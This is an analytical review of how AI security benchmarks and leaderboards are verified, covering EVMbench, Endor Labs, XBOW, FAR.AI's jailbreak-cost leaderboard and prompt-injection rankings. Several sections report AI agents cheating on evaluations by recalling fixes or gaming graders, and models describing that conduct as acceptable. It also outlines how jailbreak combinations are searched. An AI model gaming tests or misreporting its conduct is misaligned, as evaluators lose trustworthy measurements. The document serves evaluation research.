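Newer evidence comes mainly from software engineering. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) covers 177 papers that use language models. The share reporting the settings used to generate responses rose from 31% in 2023 to 49% in 2024 and 58% in 2025, an increase that is probably not due to chance. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) reviews 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 and finds modest improvements in recent years but persistent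 gaps in code, version details and documentation. Reporting in security research may have improved at a different rate, although some of these papers also deal with vulnerabilities.

Access to the code itself has improved less. Many conferences run artifact evaluation, in which volunteers examine a paper's code and data and award badges. Among the 177 papers, the share with a badge for available code was 19% in 2023, 16% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Nine papers had dead links, including two with the availability badge.

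According to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), the common badges for functional and reusable code confirm that the code can produce results, but not that it produced the published numbers. The paper also cites a finding by Olszewski and colleagues that introducing evaluation committees at security conferences did not significantly improve whether code was available or worked.

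A badge can also become outdated. About a year after conferences had awarded badges for reusable code, Angermeir and colleagues found that about half of the papers with this badge no longer met its requirements, if they ever had. Repeating the checks every year would take a lot of volunteer time, but AI agents could do part of the work. Heye and colleagues built an agent that set up 28% of the security artifacts that people had been able to run. More capable agents could probably set up more, but someone would still have to compare the output with the published results.

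## Cases in which a published result was checked

How much of a published result others can check depends mostly on what the publisher released. In the cases below, this ranged from a complete answer key to a partial description of the prompts.

### EVMbench's answer key

EVMbench tests AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released it on February 18, 2026, with 120 known vulnerabilities from 40 code audits. Agents must find the flaws (Detect), fix them (Patch) or use them to take funds in an isolated test environment (Exploit). OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% on Exploit and the older GPT-5 scored 31.9%, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*. OpenAI and Paradigm released the tasks, the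 harness and, according to Paradigm's *EVMbench* (2026), an answer key for each task.

Two weeks later, OpenZeppelin (2026) published a review of the dataset. The company sells smart contract audits and was preparing its own AI security work, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. It argued that contamination was likely because most of the vulnerabilities came from public audit reports of 2024 and 2025, and the leading models had training cutoffs between May and August 2025. The harness blocks web access, but a model could still have memorized the reports during training. OpenZeppelin did not test for this, and inferring contamination from dates can overstate the problem, as the PrimeVul test in the previous section suggested.

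OpenZeppelin's researchers also read tasks dated after August 2025, which the models were least likely to have seen, and concluded that at least four of the high-severity vulnerabilities don't exist. According to the answer key, one of them lets an attacker drain deposits by making a subtraction wrap around to a huge number, but the contract's version of the programming language cancels any transaction in which that happens. Another supposedly lets someone cancel an order twice and get two refunds, but the first cancellation erases a value that the second one needs. This objection is easier to verify than the firm's other one because anyone who can read the code can check it, so the firm's commercial interest matters less here.

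OpenZeppelin blamed the four disputed items on the uneven quality of public audit data. But all four come from tasks about Tempo, a payments blockchain. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes those tasks as an addition drawn from Tempo's own security audits, so the four items are not evidence against the public audit contests that supplied most of the benchmark.

The four disputed items, out of 120, can change a Detect score by at most 3.3 points, which matters only when agents' scores are close. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) used the open tasks to test 26 combinations of model, settings and agent software, compared with 14 in the original study. Claude Opus 4.6 led on Detect by 12 items, so the disputed items could not have decided first place. The ten combinations from sixth to 14th place were within four items of one another, so their order could easily change.

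Peng and colleagues' best Detect score, 47.5%, was close to the original best of 45.6%. On Exploit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 61.1%, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50%, depending on how much reasoning the settings allowed. Chance could explain part of the gap from the original 72.2%, because Exploit is worth only 24 points in total and the team ran most combinations once. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-5.3-Codex fell more than 20 percentage points short at all four reasoning settings.

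The team, which includes a researcher from the security firm BlockSec, also collected 22 real attacks that took place after every model it tested had been released. If memorization had inflated the EVMbench scores, one would expect lower scores on these attacks. Seven of the eight combinations scored higher, and Opus 4.6 found 13 of the 20 flaws it was graded on. However, each new task contained exactly one flaw, which a real attacker had already exploited, so the new tasks may have been easier, and the experiment does not settle whether contamination inflated the EVMbench scores.

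None of the five agents that tried to carry out the 22 attacks succeeded. Peng and colleagues say this contradicts EVMbench's conclusion that finding flaws is the main obstacle. But they used stricter conditions than EVMbench did, so the contradiction is less direct than they suggest.

OpenAI has since changed the figures in its announcement but kept the date of February 18, so two papers can cite the same page and date for different figures. The page now lists 117 vulnerabilities and Exploit scores of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 33.3% for GPT-5. OpenAI gives no reason there for the change and does not mention OpenZeppelin. Removing a single Exploit item that GPT-5.3-Codex had solved and GPT-5 had not would produce the new scores, since 17.33 points out of 24 is 72.2% and 16.33 out of 23 is 71.0%. If that is what happened, the item was probably not one of the four that OpenZeppelin called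 unexploitable, and OpenAI probably had some other reason to drop it.

### CrowdStrike's finding about DeepSeek

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned topics sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. The model produced vulnerable code 19% of the time without such phrases, and 27.2% of the time when the system prompt said the work was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, and the absolute increase is about eight percentage points.

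CrowdStrike published its system prompt template and the inserted phrases, with most company names removed. It tested 121 versions of the prompt on 50 coding tasks, with five responses to each. A language model rated the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), and its classifications of code as vulnerable or not were 91% accurate on 85 responses that a person had rated. CrowdStrike did not publish the full set of tasks, the rating model's instructions, the rating at which code counted as vulnerable, or the raw responses.

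Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses. If those responses are independent, a gap of eight points has about a 3% chance of arising by chance alone. That would be fairly good evidence from a single comparison, but CrowdStrike could make 120 comparisons with the baseline, and it did not report whether its significance tests allowed for this. A consistent effect across many prompts about the same topic would be much more convincing, but readers can't check for one without the results for each prompt.

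Two researchers in MATS, a training program for AI safety research, tried to replicate the finding and failed, as gersonkroiz reported in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They had to guess at the missing tasks and the missing instructions for the judge. They wrote 20 tasks and collected five responses to each with two of the sensitive phrases and with a neutral control. They saw no noticeable difference, including when the judge answered a yes-or-no question written for each task. They also saw none on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a public test that checks code with an automatic analysis tool instead of a judge.

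This replication is too small to refute the original claim. With 100 responses per condition, a study would detect a real difference between 19% and 27.2% only about 28% of the time. The two tests also measured different things. In the replication, the judge rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, which left little room for any phrase to raise the rate. The researchers warned that their approach might be at fault and said they had no security background.

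They had published their code and data, however, so readers of the post could examine the weakness. One reader noticed the 85% baseline and suspected that the tasks were too hard or the judge was faulty. After reading the model's responses, a commenter concluded that most of the code really was insecure. The gap between 85% and 19% may therefore come from the tasks or from the rating that counted as vulnerable, and only CrowdStrike has the material to find out. No reply from CrowdStrike appears in the discussion.

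### Endor Labs corrects its own leaderboard

Publishers sometimes check their own results. Endor Labs, a software security company, runs the Agent Security League, a leaderboard for AI agents that write code for real open-source projects. It reports how often the code works and how often it passes the security tests. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Cursor, seemed to set a security record with 24.7%. The company then inspected individual solutions and published the corrected scores in *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026).

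| Coding tool and model | Works, before | Works, after | Secure, before | Secure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.9% | 75.4% | 24.7% | 20.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 73.7% | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Cursor, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.5% | 79.3% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 78.3% | 75.4% | 16.3% | 14.0% |

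Some of the errors came from the scoring rule, which counted failed tests without checking which ones had failed. On one task, the rule allowed up to three failures, so it classified the agent's code as secure even though the code had failed two tests, including the task's only security test. In other cases, the rule rejected code that had passed every security test.

Cheating had a larger effect on the scores. The prompt told agents to work out their own solutions, but Endor Labs confirmed 182 cases in which they had recovered an existing fix. In 137 of these, the model had apparently remembered the fix from its training data. Some solutions reproduced comments hundreds of characters long, or official vulnerability identifiers that the prompt did not mention. This is much more direct evidence of memorization than OpenZeppelin's comparison of dates. In six other cases, the agent found a corrected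 copy of the software among its working files, and most of the rest involved the project's history or the web. The leaderboard's counts for individual agents add up to 202 rather than 182, and Compagna does not explain the difference.

A remembered fix is poor evidence of how an agent would handle a new flaw, which is what the leaderboard is supposed to measure. Whether remembering a fix is cheating is debatable. Compagna acknowledges that human programmers also use what they have seen before, and a model may be unable to distinguish recall from reasoning.

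Judging by the percentages, the number of tasks also appears to have changed. All eight original scores for the four newly tested combinations match whole numbers of tasks out of 166, and all eight corrected scores match whole numbers out of 179. The original scores for GPT-5.5 in Cursor already matched a total of 179. If these are the real task counts, the apparent record was 41 secure solutions out of 166, against 42 out of 179 for GPT-5.5, so Opus 4.8 led only because its score left out 13 tasks. Compagna gives no task counts that would settle this.

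Endor Labs could make these corrections because it kept detailed logs of what the agents did. It also published the old and new scores with the reasons for the changes, so readers could see which conclusions still held. Agents still produced working code far more often than secure code, and GPT-5.5 in Cursor was still the strongest on security.

### The XBOW challenges that no longer build

A benchmark can also change without any action by its publisher. XBOW, which makes an AI system for finding security flaws, released 104 hacking challenges that its competitors now use to advertise their own products, often with scores above 90%. 0sec, which makes one such product, pwnkit, reported in *the XBOW benchmark methodology and verification* that 39 of the 104 challenges failed to build on a clean machine on April 7, 2026.

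0sec made the count itself, but it lists each failed challenge by number with the cause, so others can check the claim against XBOW's public repository. The list also matches two smaller runs, in which 12 of the first 30 challenges and 21 of the first 50 failed. 0sec treats those runs as independent confirmation, but they aren't independent because they cover the same challenges. In 36 of the 39 cases, the cause was an old operating system whose files had moved to an archive, as in the container builds that Chen repaired. The repair again takes about one line per challenge.

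0sec gives three scores for its own agent:

| Version of the suite | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, counting all challenges | 45 of 104 | 43.3% |
| Original, counting only those that build | 45 of 65 | 69.2% |
| Repaired copy | 91 of 104 | 87.5% |

The first two scores come from the same run and differ only in whether a challenge that never started counts as a failure. The third counts a challenge as solved if the agent solved it in any of 74 runs with varying settings. 0sec attributes the increase to the repairs, but much of it could come from the extra attempts. In 0sec's own tests, the agent solved one challenge in eight turns and soon afterwards failed it with the same settings, so the results depend partly on luck.

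0sec also had trouble tracing its own results. A program that collected old results counted only 22 challenges solved without access to the source code, because it ignored every run that had ended in an error, even if the run had saved valid results. After 0sec fixed the program, the surviving files supported 74 solved challenges, fewer than the 91 the company had published. 0sec now labels the figure of 91 as historical.

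Several repaired copies of the suite exist, and they are not equivalent. The one 0sec uses changes only the installation files. According to 0sec, some vendors' copies also rename variables or remove comments that give hints, which can change the difficulty. A score "on XBOW" therefore means little unless it is reported with the exact copy used, the number of attempts and how challenges that don't start were handled. 0sec does not report any response from XBOW.

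### Loopholes that only transcripts reveal

Anyone can inspect an answer key or an installation file before running a test, but testers find many loopholes only after an agent has used them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for NIST, searched its old test logs for such cases. NIST defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it. The definition does not require the model to know that it is breaking a rule.

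CAISI distinguishes solution contamination from grader gaming. In solution contamination, an agent obtains the answer during the test, for instance from a description of the exercise posted online. This can happen even with tasks newer than the model's training data. In grader gaming, an agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. For example, a grader may check whether a server has reached a certain state without checking that the agent used the intended vulnerability.

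To find such cases, CAISI gave several language models the transcript of each run, the intended solution and examples of what to look for. CAISI staff then confirmed by hand every case in which cheating succeeded. Successful cheating appeared in 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, the capture-the-flag benchmark, and 4.8% of the logs for an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known vulnerabilities. The true rates may be higher, because the review could have missed some cases. Even a low average rate can distort a comparison if only some models cheat. All four successful cases on Cybench came from two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3.

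Shared transcripts let outsiders do this kind of search. The organizers of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software, store logs of the runs submitted to their leaderboard. When users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's history, others could use the old logs to measure how much this had affected the rankings, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. A table of scores would not have allowed this. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran one version of this benchmark without internet access, whereas its own agents had been online. CAISI had found no clear rule about internet access in the benchmark's documentation, and it has since decided to run its coding tests offline.

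In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined its own security tests and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This rate includes failed attempts, so it is not comparable with CAISI's figure, which counts only successful cheating. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models asked about their conduct described it as wrong less than half the time, so evaluators can't rely on a model's own account. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes scores, and knows of no successful cheating in its published results.

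### Knowing which runs a fault affected

When evaluators find a fault, they have to work out which results it affected. In 2026, several security tests that were supposed to be isolated had internet access, and some of the models reached real companies' systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three such incidents on July 30. The prompts in all three had stated that there was no internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed these runs.

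The same problem can affect a benchmark score. If a harness gave some agents web access by mistake, the evaluator has to identify the affected runs, repeat or remove them, and recalculate the score. A commentary in SC Media recommends keeping a dated record of every run with the harness version, the targets, the model and its safeguards, and the actual network access. In Anthropic's case, a record of the intended settings would have wrongly listed the affected runs as offline.

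### Why open benchmarks can look worse

These cases show that some published results contain errors, but not how common errors are, because the cases are not a random sample. Companies have more reason to examine a competitor's well-known benchmark than an obscure one, and a check that finds nothing wrong is less likely to become a blog post. The surveys of broken code are a better guide to frequency, although they measure a different kind of fault. The error rate is unknown even for EVMbench, because OpenZeppelin did not report how many items it read to find the four with errors.

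Disclosure also affects how many errors come to light. Anyone can look up EVMbench's four disputed items, but outsiders cannot check the items in CrowdStrike's full task set because CrowdStrike has not released it. The share of examined items found to be wrong would be a fairer measure than the number of known errors, but checkers would have to report how many items they examined.

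## What commercial and independent rankings disclose

Most companies that buy AI security products have no time to inspect an answer key or rerun a benchmark, so they rely on published rankings and vendors' scores. In February 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, released *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, a guide to judging firms and tools that attack AI systems to find weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the guide warns buyers against scores that come without an explanation of how the vendor calculates severity or how others can reproduce the results.

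OWASP also lists signs of good and poor vendors. A good vendor can repeat attacks that run over several messages, finds new problems with tests written for the client's system, and has people verify the serious findings. A poor one presents a stock collection of jailbreaks as its own work, promises one-click testing or complete coverage, or looks only at the text a model produces. If the email assistant from the first section had already sent out a customer list, a vendor that read only the assistant's replies would miss it.

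The German testing firm usd, in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), called OWASP's guide solid but made three criticisms. It objected to the prominence of automated tools, though it has a commercial interest here because it sells tests by human experts. Its other two objections are harder to dismiss. OWASP sets different expectations for "simple" systems such as chatbots and "advanced" ones such as agents, but usd notes that a chatbot that looks simple may handle sensitive data or trigger actions in other software. usd also argues that the guide focuses too narrowly on the AI itself, since most AI systems are built into websites, apps or other software that needs testing too.

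### How weights decide a ranking

Many rankings combine several results into one score, and the weight given to each result can determine which product ranks first. Suppose two products screen the messages that reach an AI assistant. Product A blocks 95% of jailbreaks and 60% of prompt injections, while product B blocks 80% of each.

| | Jailbreaks blocked | Prompt injections blocked | Score with equal weights | Score with 70% weight on jailbreaks |
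|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 95% | 60% | 77.5 | 84.5 |
| Product B | 80% | 80% | 80.0 | 80.0 |

If jailbreaks have weight w, A scores 95w + 60(1 − w), or 60 + 35w, and B scores 80 at any weight. A wins when w is above 20/35, or about 57%. A's vendor could pick such a weight after seeing the results, and a buyer who saw only the final scores could not tell.

A company worried about malicious emails should prefer B, whatever the published ranking. It can work this out if the publisher reports the two results separately. Separate results also show when the weights don't matter, because a product that beats another on every component ranks above it under any weights.

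Some publishers state their weights. According to pinishv, in *cisco llm security leaderboard*, Cisco tests models without added safeguards and gives equal weight to single-message and multi-message attacks. A reader who cares only about multi-message attacks can at least tell that they make up half the score.

An index also has no natural unit. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks models by the Comprehensive AI Security Index, a score for how well each one withstands widely used jailbreaks and prompt injections. F5 Labs ranks Claude Sonnet 5 first with 98.00, Claude Haiku 5.5 second with 94.61 and Grok 4.7 third with 93.31. The 1.3 points between second and third place could reflect a few more successful attacks or a few more severe ones. Readers cannot interpret the gap without the separate article in which F5 explains its method.

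Grok 4.7 does much worse in *FrontierBreach*, a ranking by another security company, PromptArmor. Attacks on the model succeeded 33.3% of the time, and it shares 11th place among 22. The two results don't necessarily conflict. PromptArmor hides attacks in long office tasks carried out by agents and ran every model at medium reasoning effort, whereas F5 Labs lists its entry as "Grok 4.7 High". But a buyer who saw only one ranking would get a very different impression of the model depending on which one it was.

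Publishers could at least agree on what counts as severe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has proposed a public rating for jailbreaks, modeled on the one security teams use for software flaws. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the rating is based on how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use.

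### The price of a jailbreak

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. FAR.AI proposes one in its leaderboard, which covers misuse in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

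Timm and colleagues began with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that an attacker can combine in hundreds of millions of ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced attacker put together. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it passed again, they tried it on all 72 requests in the area.

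| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 jailbreaks at $278 each imply a total of about $5,000. Where the search found nothing, the team calculated a lower limit on the average cost. If 0.3% of random combinations worked, 1,000 tries would all fail only about 5% of the time, so 1,000 failures give 95% confidence that the true share is below 0.3%. The limit is $14,200 for every model and area in which the search found nothing, so it gives no reason to prefer Claude Fable 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

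A cost is easier to interpret than an index of 93 or 98 because readers can compare it with what an attacker could afford. Almost anyone who wanted to misuse a model could find $58 or $278, so the nearly fivefold difference between Grok and Gemini has little practical importance.

But the cost depends on more than the safeguards. Timm and colleagues calculate it from the amount of text processed and the provider's prices, so halving those prices would halve the cost of breaking a model even if the model didn't change. The calculation leaves out the work of building the toolkit and assumes that the provider doesn't notice thousands of harmful requests and close the account. It also excludes attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which cost more to run but can work better against strong defenses. With those attacks, breaking one of the two strongest models might cost less than $14,200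 or much more.

Near-duplicates matter too. Ten versions of the same trick are less useful to an attacker than ten different tricks, because if one version fails, the others probably will as well. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number of different techniques they use between them, ignoring techniques common to all the jailbreaks. For n equally reliable jailbreaks, the effective number is

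n² / (sum of the overlaps over all ordered pairs)

where the sum includes each jailbreak paired with itself, which counts as 1. Two jailbreaks that share two of four techniques have an overlap of 0.5, so together they count as 4 / (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or about 1.33 jailbreaks. In that case the correction raises the estimated cost by half.

With this correction, an attacker who stops at the first jailbreak confirmed to be reliable would spend $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. Grok's typical cost ranged from $120 to $925 depending on how the hypothetical attacker screened candidates, but the order of the models never changed, so the ranking is much more dependable than the dollar amounts.

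The ranking of areas within a model changed under the corrected method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, lists cyber as the weakest area for Grok 4.5, at $24 to break. Under the corrected method, cyber costs $206, the most of the four areas in which the search succeeded. The announcement also describes a $58 attack that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested", although neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. Readers can catch both problems only because FAR.AI published the full report with results for each area.

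The judge may partly explain the biology result, because it missed a third of successful biology attacks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would register on only about 67% of them, short of the 75% threshold. Reaching the threshold was still possible, since the expert combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Strong filters are another likely reason. When the team sent biology requests without any jailbreak, the providers' systems blocked at least 80% of them before the model produced any text.

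Claude Fable 5's filters blocked all the plain requests in every area. That is a good result for harmful requests, but the leaderboard includes no harmless ones, so it doesn't measure how often the filters block harmless requests from chemists or security researchers.

FAR.AI discloses most of what a reader would want to know. The report gives the judge model and its thresholds, the reasoning level for each target model, the weeks of testing and the limits on response length. It also includes the kind of baseline that Chouldechova and colleagues found missing elsewhere. The team sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that makes the same comparison, applying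 the same criteria to a system's behavior with and without an attack.

The companies saw an unredacted version before publication so that they could correct errors. Governments and established researchers can request that version. The acknowledgements name the two firms that supplied expert reviewers but do not name a funder.

The report in one place defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than 75% of requests, and in another as one that works on at least 75%. With 72 requests, a jailbreak that works on exactly 54 would count as universal only under the second definition.

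### Within one attempt, or within fifteen

FAR.AI tests only jailbreaks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and also includes prompt injection. iAfrica reports that Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

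The attempt budget varies across the site. The benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse give the chance of a break within one attempt, while Gray Swan's public attack contests give the share of attempts that succeed. In the November contest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was again the easiest model to break, but only 11.4% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had an 11.4% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 84% of the time. The contest and the benchmark use different tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but most of the apparent gap could come from the number of attempts. Gray Swan labels each chart with its budget, which prevents confusion on the site, but a news report that quotes only the percentage leaves the budget out.

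The tracker's attacks come from the contests, in which people compete for prizes by breaking models whose names they don't know. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan offered $300,000 in a relaunched contest in October. Prizes probably attract stronger attacks than a fixed list of old prompts would contain. But the attacks may work best on the models that contestants practiced on, which would give an advantage to models released later. Readers can't judge this without knowing which models were in the contest that produced each set of attacks.

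PromptArmor's ranking is a partial check because it covers some of the same models with different attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives Gray Swan's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attacks | PromptArmor, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 4.3% (±2.9) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 50.0% (±7.1) |

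In separate tests, both companies found the two Gemini models far harder to compromise than Kimi K3.1 Pro. They disagree about which Gemini model is harder to compromise, but the difference is too small to matter. PromptArmor's percentages all match whole numbers out of 210, which would mean five successful attacks against Carbon and nine against Argon.

PromptArmor lists "k=5" under its table without defining it. It could mean that an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in five tries, or that the score is an average over five tries. If it is an average, the 210 results might be 42 test cases run five times each. Repeated runs of one case tend to give similar results, so an interval that treated all 210 as independent would be too narrow. PromptArmor also advertises its benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% contradicts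 this, although PromptArmor may have written the claim before that figure appeared.

Neither set of prompt injection results can substitute for FAR.AI's jailbreak tests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a third of PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against it.

### Laboratory tests of AI firewalls

Many companies also buy a separate product, often called an AI firewall, to screen a model's inputs and outputs. In spring 2026, two testing laboratories announced methods for comparing these products. The announcements describe the laboratories' plans and contain no results.

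SecureIQLab (2026) planned to test up to 20 vendors' products in 32 scenarios. Twenty-four involve a threat, such as a prompt injection or a data leak, and the other eight involve harmless material that the product should let through, such as a quotation from a malicious message. This addresses the problem with FAR.AI's leaderboard, since a firewall that blocks everything would fail those eight.

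The method also penalizes products that stop an attack without recording it. This is reasonable because a security team can't investigate an attack it doesn't know about, but the size of the penalty is another weighting choice. Suppose one product stops 95 of 100 attacks without recording them, and a second stops and records 85. A five-point penalty puts the first product ahead, 90 to 85, but a 15-point penalty puts it behind, 80 to 85. A buyer whose other software already records these events might want no penalty.

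SecureIQLab says that its method complies with the rules of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), of which it is a member. Broadly, AMTSO's standard requires laboratories to publish a test plan, notify the vendors and let them respond to the findings. SecureIQLab registered the test with AMTSO, used its template for test plans and scheduled a dispute period starting June 22. Compliance makes a test fairer to vendors, but it doesn't establish that the scenarios resemble the attacks a buyer will face, or that the results are correct. SecureIQLab announced its compliance on March 25, a week before testing was due to start, so the claim could only apply to the plan. It promised results before the Black Hat security conference in August.

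NSS Labs (2026) published its method and invited comments until May 15, but it doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance, so that they can't tune their products to them. It tests each product on the features that the vendor has publicly documented and does not aim to name a single winner. That makes sense for a buyer who wants to combine several products. However, two products' overall scores may then cover different tests, and a vendor could avoid a difficult test by not documenting the feature. To compare products, a buyer would need the results to list the features tested for each one.

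NSS Labs advertises "hundreds of thousands of attack variations". An experiment described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) suggests that such counts are a poor measure of coverage. Researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 tasks. One tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks they hadn't seen. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the copy trained on the smaller one in 11.

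The researchers attribute the gap to tools that find one working trick and keep rewording it. With only 40 tasks, chance could account for much of the gap, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defense in two of the other three setups. NSS Labs could make its number more informative by reporting how many distinct techniques the variations represent, or by correcting for overlap as FAR.AI does.

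### Who pays, and what could be public

SecureIQLab says that it funds its test entirely itself and that vendors have no influence on it. In its announcement, NSS Labs names Keysight Technologies, which makes test equipment, as lead partner but doesn't say who pays for the test. Even a laboratory that pays for its own test might later earn money from the tested vendors, for example by selling them consulting or the right to advertise a good result.

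Several publishers of rankings also sell security products. F5 produces its index with its own attack-testing product. Harmonic Security's *Introducing RiskRubric* (2025) explains that three security companies and the Cloud Security Alliance created RiskRubric, a public leaderboard of model risk. Security companies benefit when models look unsafe, because unsafe models need protection. They therefore have a reason to use strong attacks, which is useful to buyers, but also a reason to count doubtful successes. They have less reason to favor one model over another, so their rankings may be more trustworthy than their absolute attack success rates.

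Gray Swan developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks, and the tracker's change log for December 2 mentions a credit to Meta on another benchmark. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. Nvidia's model ranks last on prompt injection, which is some evidence that Gray Swan didn't favor its partner. The same change log records added results for a version of that model labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If Gray Swan made or modified this version, as the label suggests, it is grading its own work with test items that only it can see. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, a way to report errors and openly licensed chart data. These let outsiders question its results but not recheck its verdicts on individual items.

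Even nonprofit evaluators may depend on AI developers for money or for access to models. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that questions about the field's independence remain as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

Publishers have good reasons to keep some things secret. Gray Swan withholds its test items to keep them out of training data, NSS Labs hides test cases so that vendors can't prepare for them, and FAR.AI redacts its jailbreaks because criminals could use them. These reasons apply to the attacks and questions, but barely to the rest of the pipeline. F5 could publish the formula and component results beside each index score. Gray Swan could give its judge's error rates for each model, PromptArmor could define k, SecureIQLab could state the size of its penalty, and NSS Labs could list the features it tested on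 each product. None of this would help an attacker or let a developer train on the test. Danger is a weak reason to leave a score unexplained, since FAR.AI has already published most of the equivalent information about some of the most dangerous requests in any of these rankings.

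## What can be withheld and how trust can be kept

Contamination and misuse are the two serious reasons to keep part of a security benchmark secret. ISED lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold for these reasons: datasets with safety-critical content, such as detailed questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks; findings from adversarial testing that would help an attacker; and test sets at risk of contamination.

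Some of these reasons last longer than others. Evaluators can publish ordinary test questions once they stop using them, and a jailbreak loses most of its danger once developers have fixed the models it works on, but instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous. If a publisher explains why it is withholding something, readers can tell whether to expect its release later.

Commercial secrecy isn't on ISED's list. A testing company may hide its attacks because it sells them, which protects its income but not the score or the public. But commercial and safety reasons for secrecy can overlap. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) note in *Double Blind Evals* that a leading model's weights are a huge investment and may also carry capabilities that others could misuse.

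### Hiding the questions and publishing the method

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. Content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching responses to the key and the formula that combines the results. Design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They chart existing benchmarks by how open their design is and how available their content is.

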